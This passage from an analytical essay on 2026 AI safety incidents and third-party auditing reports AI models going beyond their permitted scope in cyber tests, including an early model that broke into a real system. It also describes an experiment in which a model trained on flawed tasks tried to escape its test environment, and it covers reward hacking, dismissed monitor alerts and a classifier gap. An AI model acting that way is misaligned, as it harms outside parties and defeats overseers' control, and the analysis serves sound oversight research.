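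A separate test makes the misconfiguration an even less complete explanation, because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond its permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs (about 21%), affecting real people and organisations. In Anthropic's own review, the figure was six of 141,006 runs, or roughly one in 23,500. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the tasks and the models' opportunities differed. But a very low rate across a large set of tests is weak evidence of how a model behaves in the few where it has both a reason and an opportunity to misbehave.

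In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had missed it in its first search and found it in August while gathering transcripts to send to METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

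In March, METR endorsed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, partly because weeks of public use had passed without a major incident. Neither organization knew that an early version of the model had broken into a real system in January. The report's rating could still have been correct, because an intrusion is far from a catastrophe and the released model had safeguards that the test version lacked. But the absence of known incidents was weaker evidence than it seemed, since Anthropic took seven months to notice the intrusion in its own records.

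### A gap that the frameworks did not cover

Before the incidents, Anthropic had temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, starting in April, and had begun monitoring the coding agents its staff use. "What this work missed was evaluations", Anthropic wrote, especially those run by outside partners. It monitored some high-risk tests live but generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

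The omission fits the way developers built their frameworks, which use tests to find out how dangerous a model is and then set safeguards for what the company does with it next. That order made sense when a model under test could do little harm. The August Risk Report has sections on isolating and monitoring models during training and evaluation, so by then Anthropic had at least included test conditions in its risk assessment. It published the report two weeks after disclosing the incidents, and the more detailed rules for its testing partners came later that month.

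Anthropic also looked for deeper causes and suspected that flawed training tasks had taught its models to pursue success recklessly. A model can solve such tasks only by cheating, or can cheat on them easily. In April, before it knew of the incidents, Anthropic had frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. After the incidents, it deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack outside systems, while the company's ordinary models did not misbehave to the same degree.

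In the experiment, staff tested an explanation that could have reflected badly on their own training methods. The experiment doesn't establish that flawed tasks caused the real incidents, and Anthropic says the tasks were not the sole cause. The published framework does not appear to have required the freeze or the experiment.

The same investigation found a weakness much like the one at OpenAI. Automated monitors had flagged some of the flawed training tasks, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The company had both checks on paper and had carried out both.

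### What would each kind of review have caught?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes audits that would use confidential information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against standards. The proposed levels of assurance range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. These audits would cover more than the procedural compliance review that Anthropic has promised, and the failures of 2026 give some idea of what they would add.

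| Problem | A check of the steps | A review of the substance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI let a test continue after the June alert | Staff received the alert and investigated it | Why was it acceptable for agents to probe internal systems? |
| Anthropic's test environment had an open internet connection | Nothing, unless a rule required staff to verify the connection | A trial connection would have revealed it |
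| Reviewers dismissed warnings about training tasks | A human reviewed each warning | A fresh look at a sample of dismissed warnings would have found mistakes |
| Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared | The monitoring existed | METR inferred the weakness from withheld examples |
| Anthropic understated the acceleration of its research | The Risk Report contained an estimate | METR compared the estimate with private data |

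According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers and retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Classifiers were central to the defences that Karnofsky credits to Anthropic's framework. A reviewer who checked only whether the company had deployed them would probably have answered yes throughout those eleven months. To find the gap, the reviewer would have had to check which conversations the classifiers were screening.

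Substantive review has a poor record of finding incidents, though. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Opus 4.6 intrusion had already happened by then, but Anthropic had not found it and so could not have told METR about it. Reviewers who work from a company's records also miss whatever the company has missed in them. METR's main contribution in this case was to ask for transcripts, which made Anthropic look again.

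A routine procedural rule would have done more to prevent the incidents at Anthropic. Afterwards, the company asked its testing partners to verify before every test that the environment is sealed, to state clearly which targets are out of bounds, and to monitor each run as it happens. An auditor with a checklist could confirm these steps, and this would be worthwhile because Anthropic now has good reason to think they address the danger. Working out what belonged on the checklist took a substantive investigation. But staff run tests many thousands of times, and understanding the danger doesn't help if they skip a check on a run where something is wrong.

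The reviewers' independence is also in question. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access, similar to an employee's, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff for the job and is too close to the companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

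METR's reviews are some evidence that these ties haven't made it lenient. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and suggested that the company had crossed a threshold it said it had not, which a reviewer anxious to please Anthropic would be unlikely to do. But METR has so far agreed with the company's overall conclusion each time, and nobody knows how Anthropic would treat a reviewer who called the risk unacceptable. Gyges's objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.
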